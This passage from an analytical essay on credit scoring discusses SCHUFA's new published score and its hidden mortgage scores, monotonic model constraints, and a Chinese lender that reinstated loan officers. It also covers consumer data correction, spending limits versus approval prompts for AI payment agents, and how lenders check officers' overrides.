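SCHUFA calls its product "the world's first completely transparent score" and says that individuals and companies now see the same score. But SCHUFA reports that only about 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores had switched at the launch, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50% of those companies, and 25 of the 100 largest customers, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028.

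An applicant may therefore study her points before applying to a bank that uses an older score. SCHUFA says the data for those older scores can include her date of birth. Christine Steffen, a consumer advocate whom Jäger interviewed, criticised the transition because people can't tell which score a company is using or how SCHUFA calculated it.

Some lenders can also buy more than the standard score. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The investigation found that SCHUFA had been offering banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, and that banks were requesting it about 300 times a week. Some large customers could also get extra data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new one replaces six older scores for particular industries.

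IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) argues that banks need specialised scores, since they should not assess a €500,000 property loan the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. It objects that consumers can't see these scores, although they can see the standard one. A mortgage applicant could perfectly understand the 12 published criteria and still not know why the bank considered her a risk.

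Simplifying the public score may increase demand for the other scores, because a lender that wants the lost detail must get it elsewhere. The evidence is only suggestive. SCHUFA began selling the mortgage score a few months after business customers could first test the new standard score, in April 2025.

German law may now require more disclosure. *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) reports that since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to reveal what most influences its score. In June, vzbv asked whether the new rules would reliably cover every score that companies buy from outside providers.

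Even if they do, a published score will explain only part of a lender's decision. Each lender chooses its own cut-off and may also consider income, spending and other data. The man who scored 695 can see how he got every point, but he can't tell from SCHUFA's table whether a particular bank will lend to him.

### Factors that move a score in one direction

Staying longer at an address can never reduce someone's points in the new SCHUFA score. A lender can impose the same rule on a more complex model. The model is then monotonic in that factor, meaning that moving the factor in one direction never worsens a person's prediction if their other data stay the same.

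Without this rule, quirks in the data can produce absurd reasons. Suppose that 20 of 100 past borrowers with two missed payments defaulted, but only 3 of 25 borrowers with three missed payments did. A model that copied these rates would estimate the default risks at 20% and 12%. The lender could then give a rejected applicant with two missed payments an accurate counterfactual explanation that it would have approved her if she had missed a third.

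In a points table, the lender can merge the two groups, which gives everyone in them a risk of 23/125, or 18.4%. In a gradient boosting model, the software can reject any split that would put borrowers in the wrong order. This removes the absurd explanation, although the model may still be too complex for anyone to follow.

The rule would probably make predictions more accurate here, because a gap of 8 percentage points between groups of this size could easily arise by chance. But the gap might be real if, for instance, the bank phones everyone who misses a third payment and helps them agree a repayment plan, and the rule would then discard useful information. A lender can check by comparing both versions of the model on loans that it did not use to build either.

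Advice based on such a score is still complicated, because one action can change several criteria. A person who has never had an instalment loan gets 9 points for her SCHUFA loan record. If she takes one out, her 9 points fall to 0 while the loan is open, and she also loses points for having borrowed in the past 12 months. Once she has repaid the loan as agreed, she gets 19 points for her loan record. The loan therefore lowers her score at first and may raise it later.

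### Bringing people back

The small-business lender in Zhejiang studied by Chen and colleagues gave loan officers the final say again in mid-2023, after two and a half years of full automation. It did so because of a new cap on interest rates and growing competition for borrowers. Chen and colleagues do not list distrust of the model among the lender's reasons.

A cap on interest rates makes soft information more valuable. As a simplified example, suppose a one-year loan of 100 yuan costs the lender 6 yuan to fund, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. To break even at default probability p, the lender must charge

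interest rate = 1.06 / (1 − p) − 1

The lender breaks even at an interest rate of 17.8% if the borrower's probability of default is 10%, and at 32.5% if it is 20%. With rates capped at 24%, it can't afford to lend to anyone whose probability of default is above 14.5%. Before the cap, it could still lend at a high rate to a good borrower whose probability of default the model had wrongly estimated at 20%. With the cap, it must refuse her unless an officer finds out that her real risk is closer to 10%.

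The company hired experienced officers from other financial institutions, none of whom had made its decisions before 2021. The model suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term even when it recommends a refusal, so an officer who wants to approve the loan can start from those figures.

Whether such a change is profitable depends on loan size. Officers add an estimated 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000 yuan, enough to pay for a half-hour interview if their time costs less than about 400 yuan an hour. On a loan of 5,000 yuan, the same percentage is about 10 yuan. The estimate covers only approved loans, but the lender also pays for interviews that end in a refusal.

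Applicants can use the interview to describe circumstances the model didn't include. This can make the decision more accurate, but the model remains opaque because the interview can't show how the model combined more than 20,000 variables.

Some investment firms, such as Vanguard, add human advisers to automated advice. Research on the American hybrid service and the German savings bank suggests that these advisers can make clients more willing to stay and to follow recommendations, without improving the recommendations.

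Other firms, such as Wealthfront and some American car lenders, have kept people out of the process. The large car lender that tested a machine against its own underwriters had a clear financial reason to prefer the machine. Automation makes even more financial sense for small loans and accounts, because half an hour of an employee's time costs the same however little the customer borrows or invests.

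### Controls for customers

SCHUFA names "influenceability" as one of the principles behind its new score, along with explainability, transparency and fairness. People can use the published rules to time their applications. SCHUFA gives 117 points to someone with no inquiries or new contracts for current accounts and cards in the past 12 months and none to someone with three or more, but it counts several within 28 days as one. A customer who asks three banks within a fortnight therefore has one inquiry counted against her, rather than the three that would lose her all 117 points if she asked them months apart.

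Knowing the rule has raised the first customer's score without making her more likely to repay. If many people time their inquiries to protect their scores, the number of inquiries will become a weaker sign of risk, and SCHUFA may have to change the criterion. Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to plan ordinary decisions, such as changing provider, around the score.

Being able to correct wrong data is more valuable, because it can make the score more accurate as well as more acceptable. Jäger explains that people can get a free copy of their data several times a year. If a debt they have paid still appears as open, the company they owed must report the payment. If SCHUFA made the mistake, they should write to it with evidence and ask it to delete the entry.

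Getting data corrected doesn't always go smoothly. One man in vzbv's report wanted to correct the length of time he had lived at his address, a criterion worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that he would have to pay for, and did not tell him where its information had come from. Another man wrote in early April to ask for information and a correction, and said in May that he had received no reply. Customers need someone who will look at their particular case, and a contact address alone can't guarantee that.

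Customers need different controls when software acts for them, because they may learn of a mistake only after the money has gone. In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, agents that act within predefined rules were more common than agents that need human approval for certain actions. If a customer limits an agent to moving £200 at a time and £500 a month, it can misplace no more than £500 in a month, however opaque its reasoning.

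If the agent instead has no limit but must ask before each transfer, her protection depends on how carefully she reads the requests. Suppose it proposes 20 wrong transfers of £200 in a month. If she approves one in ten, the agent wrongly moves £400. If she has got used to pressing "yes" and approves half, it wrongly moves £2,000.

Consumers in the FCA's survey preferred an AI agent that asks permission over one that acts on its own. Asking permission may therefore win a firm more customers, but a strict spending limit may protect them better, and a firm could use both. Neither control explains the agent's choices, and neither makes them more accurate unless the customer spots a mistake the agent missed.

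### Rules for overrides

The Chinese lender requires officers to write down the reasons for each decision and any new information from the interview. These records make the decision easier for the company to understand, though not necessarily for the applicant.

Written reasons also let the lender check an officer's judgment later. If an officer approves a loan because a lawsuit should end within two months, the lender can find out whether it did, but it can't check a note that the applicant "seemed reliable". The lender also assigns applications at random, which makes it harder for an officer to pick out a friend's file, though officers still seem to have favoured borrowers from their home provinces.

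Some lenders also limit what staff may approve. A limit based on a single number is easy to understand and enforce, but it can shift bad decisions to the other side of the limit instead of preventing them, as the American car lender's 125% rule did.

A lender can also judge officers by how their loans turn out. The Chinese company has done this since July 2024, using loans approved in the previous 12 months. A shorter period, such as a month, would have been unfair because chance could easily make a careful officer look reckless. The company's 24 officers approved an average of about 770 loans each in 2024, or 64 a month. If 16% of loans default on average, chance alone would typically move an officer's default rate by 4.6 percentage points for a month's loans, but by only 1.3 points for a year's.

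Even 12 months is short for these loans, because officers gave borrowers an average of 25 months to repay. Defaults in the second year would come too late to count. An officer could therefore improve her record by approving long loans with low early payments, unless the company also followed older loans.

Reviewing files is quicker than waiting for defaults, but reviewers can miss the problem, as they did at the large American bank that paid its officers bonuses for lending more. A reviewer who reads only the file can't see doubts that the officer chose not to write down.

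Default rates, by contrast, cover only the loans an officer approves, so an officer judged on them alone could protect herself by refusing every doubtful applicant. Counting approvals as well, as the Chinese lender does, discourages this but tempts officers who have fallen behind to approve weak applications. Neither measure identifies refused applicants who would have repaid.
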